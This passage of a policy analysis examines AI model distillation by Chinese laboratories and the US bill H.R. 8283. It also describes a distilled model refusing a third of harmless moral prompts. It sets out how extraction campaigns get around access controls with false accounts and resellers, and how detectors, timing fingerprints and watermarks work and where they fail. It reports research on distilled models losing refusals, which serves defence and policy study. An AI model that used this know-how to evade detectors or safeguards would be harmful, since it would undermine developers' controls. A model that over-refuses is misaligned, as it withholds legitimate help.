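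Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. Lambert offered the closest thing to an estimate in February. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the far larger amounts taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs, since the set of worked examples for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' capabilities.

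Part of that estimate is out of date, because Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was about 80 times the number Lambert dismissed. Its count for Alibaba was much higher than DeepSeek's. The effect is hard to call negligible at that scale, though both counts include customers' requests that the companies merely passed on.

Later events also weaken the argument in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while those inside big technology groups can use data from their other businesses. When the article appeared, Anthropic had not accused any of the big groups. The largest campaign it has since reported is Alibaba's, which suggests that having plenty of data does not remove the temptation to distil.

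Lambert has nevertheless become more sceptical about how much copying helps. He writes in *How distillation is used today* that a teacher model's examples are only the start of a long process, and that they account for a shrinking share of the final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning. He expects them to help most when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which is a further reason to doubt Kratsios's claim that Moonshot built K3 from it.

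The Zyphra essay also attributes the big advances to reinforcement learning, where the usual obstacles are a shortage of varied practice tasks and unreliable checking of answers. Text from a teacher model solves neither problem. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's changes to reinforcement learning, and calls Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents homegrown. He wants Washington to be ready to sanction laboratories for large-scale fraud, so he has no obvious reason to play down what they gained from copying.

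Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese models. It cites Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to extract reasoning from leading models and avoid detection. These papers are good evidence of intent and effort, but they can't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. Measuring that would require a company to train the same model with and without text from the leading model and publish both results.

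Chinese developers can also learn a great deal from American research without querying any American model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with developing reasoning models and other major innovations, and anyone can imitate a published idea. The sceptics have the stronger argument about finished models, since distillation does not explain most of what those models can do. But companies would be unlikely to work so hard to get Claude's reasoning if it were of little use to them, and the most plausible benefit is a faster start on new skills.

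### Do copies lose the teacher's safeguards?

Just Security also warns that extracted capabilities, "stripped of safety and security constraints", reach the Chinese military. Distillation does leave out some of these constraints, because the filters that screen a closed model's prompts and replies run on the owner's computers and are not copied. The student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests as the teacher does, but someone who collects solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has good reason to discard them.

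Distillation can also make a student model less likely to refuse harmful requests than it was before. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using larger models as teachers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights then complied with 40 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, up from 12 per cent. A Gemma model with 2 billion weights rose from 16 to 51 per cent in another test. But Gemma reached 53 per cent when the researchers trained it on the same instructions without a teacher, so the damage seems to come from further training in general. The damage also depended on formatting, as Gemma's figure rose only to 19 per cent when they left out the special markers that separate the turns of a chat.

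Training on the teacher's refusals may not solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after learning from refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, perhaps because training magnified the teacher's small weaknesses. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students stayed less safe than their teachers even after learning the teachers' reasoning about safety, and attributed part of the gap to the students' base models.

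Other results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked private information in 5 per cent of cases in one test, compared with 22 per cent for an ordinary instruction-trained model. It also refused 32 per cent of harmless prompts about moral questions, while the ordinary model refused almost none.

So a copy does not reliably inherit the original model's safeguards, but its developer can add its own, as DeepSeek says it did with R1. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the model safer with a risk control system added. It also acknowledged that outsiders could undo the built-in protections by training the public weights further.

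## What would the bill count as an attack, and who could be accused?

Of the fourteen terms defined in Section 3 of H.R. 8283, the two most important here are "model extraction attack," which describes the conduct, and "entity of concern," which determines which foreign people and companies the government would investigate for it. Both definitions are broader than the bill's title suggests. Whether something is an attack can depend on the wording of a private contract, and an entity of concern can come from any foreign country, including an ally.

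### The definition of a model extraction attack

In the version that Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a model extraction attack is the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities for the purpose of replicating, developing, training or improving another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls (technical, contractual or other), identity checks or geographic restrictions;
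- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- breach terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs, or interactions with it, to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Chinese campaigns involved all of these, but one is enough to count as an attack. Suppose a foreign company opens an account under its own name, in a country where the model's owner does business, and trains a rival model on the replies. If the owner's terms specifically forbid such training, this is a model extraction attack even though the company deceived no one.

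The definition sets no minimum amount of copying. The *s1* experiment needed only 1,000 examples from Gemini, and a foreign team that collected that many in breach of the owner's terms would meet the definition, as would Alibaba with its reported 151 million exchanges. The copier also does not have to know about the prohibition, whereas a seller of accounts has to act "knowingly and intentionally".

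The bill doesn't define "capabilities", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers indirect uses of a model. Training on a model's replies clearly extracts capabilities. Having a model grade answers, as DeepSeek and Zhipu did with Claude, probably does too. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software. If writing software counts as extraction to "develop" another model, everyday programming help might also count for any foreign AI company whose contract forbids it. The word "extracting" suggests that the drafters meant something narrower, but an agency could argue for the wider reading.

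Training is not an attack if it complies with the owner's terms, falls "within a permitted exception" or has the owner's express authorization. The bill doesn't explain what a permitted exception is, but the May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract for businesses defines the phrase. There, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune models through OpenAI's own services. They may also use output to train a model whose main purpose is to classify or organize data, such as a small program that sorts a shop's emails, provided they don't distribute or sell it.

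### Inferring the copier's purpose

A developer usually can't see what a customer does with the replies, so the bill lets the government infer the purpose of the querying from "the totality of circumstances". It lists four kinds:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries;
- their concentration on specific capabilities;
- the coordinated use of multiple accounts;
- a correlation between the queries and the development timeline of another AI model.

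Anthropic's February case against MiniMax, which relied partly on the number and timing of the exchanges, fits this list closely.

The list is open-ended, and the bill doesn't set a standard of proof or require a minimum number of these circumstances. Honest customers can match several of them. For example, a software company making a comparison chart for buyers might have a dozen engineers test Claude against its own model from separate accounts in the month before a launch. Its queries would be concentrated, coordinated and suspiciously timed, and the agencies would have to weigh the company's explanation against that pattern.

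The inference also covers only the purpose of the querying. The government would still have to show that the querying took one of the three forms and identify who was behind it, which is a separate technical problem.

### Which models the bill protects

The definition of a closed-source AI model, described earlier, depends partly on whether the owner has "willingly" shared the weights, so a model doesn't lose this status if its weights leak. Read literally, though, the definition could exclude a model whose owner gives the weights to a cloud company to host, because the owner has willingly shared them with a third party. The drafters probably meant public release, since the next words are "or otherwise made publicly available".

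The owner is whoever holds enough intellectual property or contractual rights to control other people's access to the model. It need not have developed the model, but it must be a "United States person". A Chinese laboratory that distilled a closed model owned by a French company would therefore not commit a model extraction attack under the bill, even if it used false accounts.

The bill defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't a "United States person", but it never defines that term. American sanctions rules normally use it for citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone physically in the country. If the agencies adopted that meaning, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company would be a United States person.

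### Countries and entities of concern

China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia would be countries of concern from the start. The government could add others only from Country Group D:5, the export regulations' list of countries under US arms embargoes, as it stood on 1 January 2026. It would have to base each designation on the assessments of extraction attacks that the bill requires, and publish a notice. Iran and North Korea are on the D:5 list but would not count automatically. By contrast, Johnson reports that the sponsors name both in the AI Cyber Defense Act, alongside China and Russia.

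This is the only definition the House Foreign Affairs Committee changed at markup, the 22 April session where it amended and approved the bill. In the original text, the Secretary of State would designate further countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) gives that job to the Secretary of Commerce, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists no other amendment to the bill. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the whole bill to the annual defence policy bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the April definition of an attack word for word, including a reference to accounts working "in a coordinated matter", presumably a typo for "manner".

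A foreign person or entity becomes an entity of concern in any of three ways:

- it is located or has its headquarters in a country of concern, or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there;
- it operates under the direction or control of such an entity;
- it is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on a closed model that a United States person owns.

Location alone would make almost everyone in China and Russia an entity of concern. Because the definition also refers to parent companies, it covers, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The label carries no penalty by itself. It identifies the group in which the government would look for attackers.

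Any foreign company that is an attacker counts as an entity of concern, wherever it is, so the bill focuses on China and Russia but is not legally limited to them. In Johnson's account, the AI Cyber Defense Act has no such catch-all, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to designate an attacker from another country by name.

The remaining definitions identify the congressional and export-policy committees involved and take the meanings of words such as "export" and "item" from existing trade law.

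### Sellers of accounts

A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally creates, sells, brokers or otherwise provides accounts that let entities of concern use a closed model despite the owner's location restrictions. The provider doesn't have to know that anybody is distilling. Since every programmer in Shanghai is an entity of concern, a reseller that sold Claude access only to programmers there who wanted coding help would still meet the definition.

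The bill has an exception for services that create or transmit location information so that people in countries of concern can reach the internet for free expression. This describes a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A VPN company doesn't normally supply accounts, but without the exception someone might argue that it "otherwise provides access" to them. The protection applies "on the basis of this activity alone", so a VPN company that also sold ready-made ChatGPT accounts would lose it. The exception also doesn't protect users who carry out extraction attacks through the VPN.

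The bill seems to leave a gap for sellers in third countries. Its first assessment must determine which entities of concern are fraudulent account network providers. An independent broker in Vietnam that sells accounts to Chinese laboratories would be such a provider but not an entity of concern, because it isn't in a country of concern, isn't directed by a company from one and doesn't extract anything itself. The later, routine assessments aren't limited to entities of concern, so the agencies could consider the broker for the Entity List after one of them. But the bill's blocking sanctions apply only to entities of concern, so the President would need some other authority to freeze the broker's property.

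### Hard cases

A Chinese university that trains a model on a closed American model's replies, while following the owner's terms, is an entity of concern because it is based in China, but it hasn't committed an attack under the bill. It might struggle to find terms it could follow, since OpenAI's business contract confines use to a list of supported countries and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. If the university used a proxy service, it would be getting around a geographic restriction. It might still have a defence if it trained only an in-house classifier of the kind OpenAI permits, because the bill excludes training that either complies with the terms or falls within a permitted exception. OpenAI would surely reply that the exception is only for customers who were entitled to use the service.

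A French start-up could be accused if it trained a competing chatbot on replies from a legitimate OpenAI account. France isn't a country of concern, but the breach of OpenAI's terms would be a model extraction attack, and carrying out the attack would make the start-up an entity of concern. It could then be publicly listed and penalized in the same way as DeepSeek could. The start-up might lose that status by stopping, because the definition covers a foreign company that "is conducting or attempting" an attack, but a Chinese company would remain an entity of concern after it stopped. Nothing in the definition rules out cases like the French one, though the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities", which suggests that it doesn't foresee many of them.

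An American company could do what the French start-up did and face none of the bill's penalties. Its conduct would fit the definition of an attack, which doesn't mention nationality, but the company would not be an entity of concern. (This assumes that "foreign" in "foreign person or entity" applies to both nouns. Otherwise, the government could sanction American companies under a bill about foreign adversaries, which can't be what the drafters wanted.) The model's owner would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary law. OpenAI's contract, for instance, lets it suspend a customer, go to arbitration or seek a court order against unauthorized use.

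Huizenga told WIRX that the bill was a response to the copying of weights, among other things, but its wording doesn't fit weight theft well. The definition of an attack first refers to "extracting" and then to "such querying", and the three forms it lists are all forms of querying. A hacker who copies a file of weights from a server hasn't queried the model. An agency could argue that "such querying" loosely means "such extracting", in which case breaking into the server would count as getting around a technical access control. Congress could remove the doubt by changing "querying" to "extracting". As written, the more natural reading leaves weight theft to the laws on hacking and trade secrets, though the definition would fit better if the thief later queried the stolen model to train a new one.

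Training on chatbot answers that other people have posted online also falls outside the definition. DeepSeek picked up many of OpenAI's answers this way, but collecting web pages isn't querying OpenAI. The people who posted the answers generally had a right to them. Under OpenAI's business contract, the customer owns the output, and the restrictions on its use bind the customer, not other people who read it. A wider definition would also be awkward for American developers. Johnson notes that they face lawsuits from media organizations, artists and others who say the developers trained on their work without permission.

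SenseTime's reported purchase of transcripts falls between using text from web pages and querying a model directly. If SenseTime had asked the vendors to query Claude for it, the government could reasonably treat their queries as SenseTime's own. But if the vendors were reselling conversations that programmers had with Claude for their own purposes, nobody queried Claude to train a model. Buying second-hand conversations may therefore be a legal way around the definition, at least if the government can't show that the buyer arranged for them.

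A safety researcher in London might send a model a hundred thousand prompts to see which ones get past its safeguards. This work would show most of what the bill treats as signs of copying, because the queries are numerous, structured and concentrated on specific capabilities. The researcher is probably also bypassing technical controls, which OpenAI's contract forbids. But this isn't a model extraction attack, because the purpose is to test the model rather than build another. If the researcher uses the results to train something, such as a filter that recognizes dangerous replies, that filter may well be "another AI model", and the researcher would then need either the owner's permission or an exception in the terms. An American colleague doing the same work would face no risk under the bill.

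### Should a private contract decide who faces sanctions?

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to narrow the definition and then pass the bill. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little or no risk to security. She concludes, "Federal sanctions should not hinge on violating a company's terms of service."

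The contracts differ in what they forbid. OpenAI's business terms forbid developing competing models. Anthropic's terms for schools go further and forbid customers to use its services to build any "competing product or service" without approval. OpenAI's terms for education users prohibit extracting output "automatically or programmatically", which could apply to a student who runs a simple script.

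The bill's provision on terms covers only breaches of those that "specifically prohibit" using outputs or interactions to build or improve another model, so someone who used Claude to build a rival product that wasn't an AI model would be outside it. But the provision on access controls could also cover other breaches, because it includes *contractual* controls. OpenAI's business contract bars customers from sharing login details and from buying or selling API keys, the codes that identify an account to the service. A foreign student who borrowed a friend's key to train a small model might well be using "unauthorized credentials" or evading a contractual control, even if the model didn't compete with anything.

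Maldonado is less persuasive on how often the important terms change. Anthropic's ban on training competing models has almost the same wording in an older set of its commercial terms as in its terms for schools. OpenAI can amend its business contract by posting a new version on its website, but it promises at least thirty days' notice of most changes that materially affect a customer.

OpenAI forbids models that compete with its "products and services", so the ban covers more models each time OpenAI enters a new business, even if its wording stays the same. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover synthetic voices, financial tools and a website builder, among many other things. A specialized model that a foreign company had been training with OpenAI's permission could become a competitor, and further training would then be an attack under federal law. OpenAI would have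 caused this without consulting Congress, and perhaps without intending to.

Maldonado would define the conduct as requiring both intentional account fraud and systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This would exclude the French start-up, which was honest about its account, and the student with the borrowed key, whose project was small. It would still cover nearly all the querying campaigns that Anthropic has described, since they relied on large numbers of fraudulent accounts. On the present evidence, Congress would give up little by adopting this definition.

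The best reply is that only permission distinguishes legitimate distillation from an attack, and the owner of a closed model gives or withholds permission in the contract. Even a fraud test depends on the contract to some extent, because lying about one's location matters only if the owner has restricted where people may use the model. A fraud requirement could also be easy to avoid. A laboratory that now uses false accounts might set up a real company in a permitted country, register truthfully and extract just as much. Maldonado's wording would not cover that, although the bill's present wording would.

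Supporters can add that a breach of terms leads to no automatic penalty, and Just Security stresses that the assessment would create an evidentiary record before any penalty. This is a good answer to the fear that the government would freeze a start-up's bank account over a contract clause. It is a weaker answer to concerns about public naming, because the government would have to list the entities of concern it identified as recent attackers. It also relies on officials to overlook cases that the law plainly includes.

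The objection is therefore strongest when a company from outside the countries of concern has been honest about its identity and only broken its contract. Congress could address those cases without adopting Maldonado's whole test by requiring fraud or evasion before a company from outside those countries could become an entity of concern. Breaches without deception would still count for Chinese and Russian companies, where the supporters' worry about evasion matters most.

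### Protecting research

The bill protects researchers who have the model owner's permission. For others, it has no exemption based on the research's purpose or size, or on whether the results are public. FDD Action says the bill already protects legitimate research because it separates authorized distillation from illicit extraction. But a company could refuse permission for a study that might embarrass it, and a foreign academic who went ahead and trained a model on the outputs would be carrying out an attack under the bill.

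Maldonado proposes safe harbours (categories of conduct the law exempts in advance) for academic research, legitimate security testing and open-source development. The exemption for security testing is the easiest to justify, since most testing already falls outside the bill's definition and a clear rule would mainly reassure people. An academic exemption would need limits, or a company could have a cooperating university do its distillation.

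A safe harbour for open-source development would be the riskiest option. Alibaba, Zhipu and several of the other accused companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a broad exemption would protect some of the campaigns that led to the bill. Congress could avoid this by denying the exemption to anyone who used false accounts or evaded the owner's access controls. This would restore Maldonado's emphasis on fraud.

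She also wants Congress to state that the US government may distil models it has lawfully bought or licensed. She worries about military agencies, which have an incentive to get around commercial models' refusals through training. But the bill applies only to foreign attackers, so the government would face no penalty even without such a statement. The statement would mostly help American diplomats explain how the government's own distillation differs from the distillation they complain about.

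## How can copying be detected and traced to a company?

To apply these definitions, an agency would need evidence that someone had copied a model and a way to identify them. It could look in the logs of the company that owns the copied model, or in the suspect model itself. Logs can show who collected the copied model's replies, but usually not what they did with them. Tests of the suspect model may show that its developer trained on another model's replies, but not how the developer got them.

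### Patterns in the owner's logs

A single prompt rarely reveals copying, so developers look for large volumes of similar prompts from linked accounts, a pattern similar to the circumstances listed in the bill. In February Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts to one another through identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then traced the accounts to individual researchers through data attached to the requests. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same people active on their own platforms. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage.

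Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whether a whole batch of prompts differs from ordinary traffic. Their software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the new batch, X, with a batch of past prompts from ordinary customers, Y:

discrepancy = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

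If both batches contain the same mix of prompts, the three averages are about equal and the discrepancy is close to zero. If the averages are 0.6 within X, 0.4 within Y and 0.3 between them, the discrepancy is 0.4. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other and taking the level that 95 per cent of the discrepancies stay below, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

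They tested it on 14 pairings of ordinary prompts with prompts from published extraction methods, in batches of 1,500. It caught every batch that consisted only of extraction prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches when extraction prompts made up a tenth of the batch, but only 59 per cent when they made up a twentieth. This is a serious weakness because resellers mix copiers' requests with those of other customers.

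The method also depends on a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When 5 per cent of that sample came from extraction campaigns, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7 per cent, and a developer could easily include prompts from a campaign it hasn't yet noticed. Real customers would probably trigger false alarms more often than the 0.3 per cent in the test, because the test's ordinary batches came from the same source as the sample. A company that spends all day translating patents might look unusual without doing anything wrong.

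### Linking accounts by their timing

Checking the content of prompts may expose only some of a campaign's accounts. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) reports that an earlier content test identified 12 to 31 per cent of them, though nearly all the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. Khilar's new method uses timing to look for the accounts that test missed.

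Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the full reply and then picks another account at random. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. Forty unrelated customers wouldn't take turns like this. The method measures turn-taking with a ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each account

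R is about 1 for unrelated accounts, because the variances of independent quantities add up. If each of the eight copies is busy 80 per cent of the time, R is about 0.2.

Khilar gave the method a fifth of a campaign's accounts and had it rank all the others by how well their timing fitted. With 20 minutes of data, it ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time for several common ways of sharing accounts. Some of these tests hid the campaign among up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. For one other way of sharing accounts, the ranking was no better than chance. In a related test of whether a given group of accounts was working together, the method wrongly flagged up to 4 per cent of randomly chosen groups.

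According to the paper, timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why they do. This is the method's main weakness, because honest companies also spread work over several accounts. Khilar included one such company in the trials, and the method linked its accounts perfectly.

### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers if copiers are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent (the number Anthropic reported in February). Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 innocent ones, so only about 19 per cent of the roughly 122,600 flagged accounts are fraudulent. The table shows how much that share rises with fewer false alarms or with a second check that has the same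 error rates as the first.

| Detector (illustrative) | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 22,800 | 99,760 | 19% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 22,800 | 9,976 | 70% |
| 1% false alarms, then a second check | 21,660 | 998 | 96% |

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of its own classifier (a program that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable) below 0.1 per cent. That figure seems to refer to blocked requests, although Khilar applies it to account bans. The rate for requests can't be used as the rate for accounts, because a customer who sends thousands of requests has many chances to be wrongly flagged.

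The classifier also works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which deals with harmful content and not distillation, explains that the first check can use little compute and flag fairly readily because a more accurate check then examines whatever it flags. The last row of the table is still too optimistic, since it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both may well wrongly flag a customer with unusual habits.

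Outsiders have little to check these rates against. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 of the bans. But those figures cover bans for every reason, and some innocent customers will have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

A list that is 19 per cent correct is good enough for deciding whose identity to check, but far too inaccurate to justify sanctions. The agencies would need other evidence about each company before naming it.

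### Traces in the suspect model

The crudest evidence of copying is a model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, but it could have learned to do that from web pages. More careful tests measure how closely the suspect model resembles one it may have been trained to copy. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the suspect model's weights but not the original's, and can also pick the most likely original from several candidates. This test suits Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) instead assumes the investigator can query both models.

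But two models can resemble each other for reasons other than copying. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared student models with two teacher models, A and B, all of which classify network traffic and are not language models. Every student's scores matched A's more closely than B's, even those of a student trained without any teacher, which had a correlation of 0.749 with A's and 0.707 with B's. A test that chose the closer teacher would have wrongly named A as that student's source.

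The researchers addressed this by testing whether a distilled student model resembled its teacher more than an undistilled version of the student did. An investigator can't make the same comparison for Kimi K3, because only Moonshot could train a version of it without Claude's replies.

A watermark avoids this problem because the owner adds the evidence to the model's replies in advance. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes watermarks as statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that can be detected later and don't lower the quality of the text. In one common scheme, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each point in a reply, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model trained on enough of these replies may learn the same bias.

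Suppose, as an illustration, that the owner collects 10,000 words from a suspect model. An innocent model should use about 5,000 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect uses 5,200, it is four standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. (This treats each word as an independent coin toss, which real text only roughly resembles.)

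*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tested a watermark designed to survive distillation. The test separated every marked student from the unmarked models and, with one key per model, raised no false alarms on ten unmarked teachers or their students. But a true false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would still produce ten clean results 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out only higher rates at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When the researchers tried 100 keys on each model, there were a few false alarms, all from the same two keys. An owner would therefore have to choose and test its key before accusing anyone.

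The student models in that study also learned from the teacher's probabilities or its internal workings. A copier outside the company normally gets only text, so the detection results may not apply to the campaigns that concern Congress.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had learned from marked text, directly or indirectly. If the text came from Claude, the model's developer might have queried Claude, bought transcripts, collected web pages containing its replies, or trained on the outputs of another model that had copied Claude. Only querying Claude clearly fits the bill's definition of an attack. Watermarks also can't reveal copying from replies sent before the owner started using them, and Anthropic's September account of its defences doesn't mention watermarks.

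### Which company was behind the accounts?

Even good evidence of copying does not by itself show which company ordered it. Chinese laboratories mostly reach Claude through resellers, whose accounts hide the customer. Anthropic says the resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The name on an account may therefore belong to a victim. In another case in the same report, an account used to write a scientific grant application was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. According to the September advisory, some intermediaries also automatically obscure data about the user.

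Laboratories share these networks, too. When Anthropic banned the first large pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts had also been passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who blamed Alibaba for everything in the pool would exaggerate its campaign and miss the other two. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided shared traffic in its own counts. Khilar's method wouldn't solve this, because even if it grouped the accounts correctly, the group would belong to the reseller.

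To identify the customer, investigators need evidence that the reseller wouldn't have added. The best evidence is the internal code and training plans that some laboratories put in their prompts. Network addresses and staff names are useful too, but an employee may not be using an account for company work. Engineers at DeepSeek, for example, may want help with their own programming. The case against the company is stronger when many accounts share a payment method and send the same unusual kind of request.

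Purchased transcripts are even harder to trace. The model owner's logs record the original users' conversations but not the laboratory that later buys them. Investigators would need evidence from the seller, from the suspect model or, as Anthropic apparently obtained with SenseTime, from the laboratory's use of Claude to handle the data.

### Did a government help?

In the September advisory, the agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they do not accuse it of ordering or paying for them. A developer probably can't tell from its logs whether the government did either.

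Chinese state bodies do appear in Anthropic's logs, but as customers of Chinese AI companies. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. This suggests that the user didn't know about the forwarding, since the military probably wouldn't want an American company to have the footage. Proof of government help would more likely come from intelligence about money, orders or access to state computers, which the agencies might have but Anthropic wouldn't.

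### Making the replies less useful

Tracing a campaign takes time, so developers also try to give copiers less to collect. Anthropic focuses on limiting access to Claude's reasoning. In its own tests, reported by 许, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Summaries therefore remove a useful part of the gain from copying, but the student model still scores well.

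With its newer models, Anthropic also stops new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning. It sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block. It can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. By October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempts.

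The 90 to 99 per cent reduction that Anthropic announced that month was in the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A fall that large is probably real, but Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognizes, so both the earlier and later counts would omit campaigns that its detectors miss.

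Measures against copying burden some honest customers. Some developers have had to update their software, and customers still pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and it acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier for an AI developer.

The September advisory also recommends subtly altering replies to suspected copiers to make the replies less useful as training data. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined one such defence and found that its success depended on what they assumed about the attacker, including how many queries and how much other data it had. They warn that vague claims about such defences can create a false sense of security. False alarms are also worse with altered replies than with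 a ban, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive poorer answers without knowing it.

### The case for sharing data between laboratories

A company that meets resistance when copying one developer's models can switch to another's, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable. Each developer may then see only part of the copying campaign.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public. Chan thinks that sharing information between American laboratories could help and that the government could encourage it. For example, a payment card that looks ordinary to OpenAI might be one that Anthropic has already linked to a reseller.

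Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Some coordination also takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But according to Just Security, the companies limit what they share because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. Just Security argues that the law would probably allow them to share narrow security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, but expects cautious company lawyers to slow such sharing until the government clearly states that it is allowed. It recommends guidance like the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, followed by statutory protection.

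The bill would create a channel from the developers to the government, but it doesn't address the antitrust question. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo, recommends that Congress have the agencies investigate the legal barriers and propose solutions, while protecting competition and customers' privacy. That caution seems right, because if developers copied one another's lists of suspects, a customer wrongly flagged by one could lose access to every leading American model. Copied lists would also make weak evidence look stronger, because a company could see its own suspicion repeated on another's list and mistake it for confirmation.

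## What would agencies have to do, and who would be publicly named?

Section 4 of H.R. 8283 would make the Secretary of Commerce responsible for deciding which foreign companies had copied American models and for publishing their names. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave Commerce this role when it amended the bill in April 2026. Commerce would have to coordinate with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which normally brings together Commerce, State, Defense and Energy to settle disagreements over export licences. Section 4 doesn't specify what happens if those agencies disagree about a company.

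### The first assessment

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to complete an assessment covering eight subjects:

1. which entities of concern have carried out model extraction attacks, and which are fraudulent account network providers (sellers of accounts that get around a model's location limits);
2. which countries the attacks came from, and where the account sellers are;
3. which government bodies in countries of concern, if any, gave the attackers or sellers material assistance;
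4. the methods used, including the locations of the sellers' offices and data centres and the number of attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years;
5. the strengths and weaknesses of ways to detect attacks;
6. the economic and security consequences of successful attacks in the same two years;
7. what the government is doing to help American developers detect and deter attacks, and to punish the attackers;
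8. a diplomatic strategy for getting allies to help.

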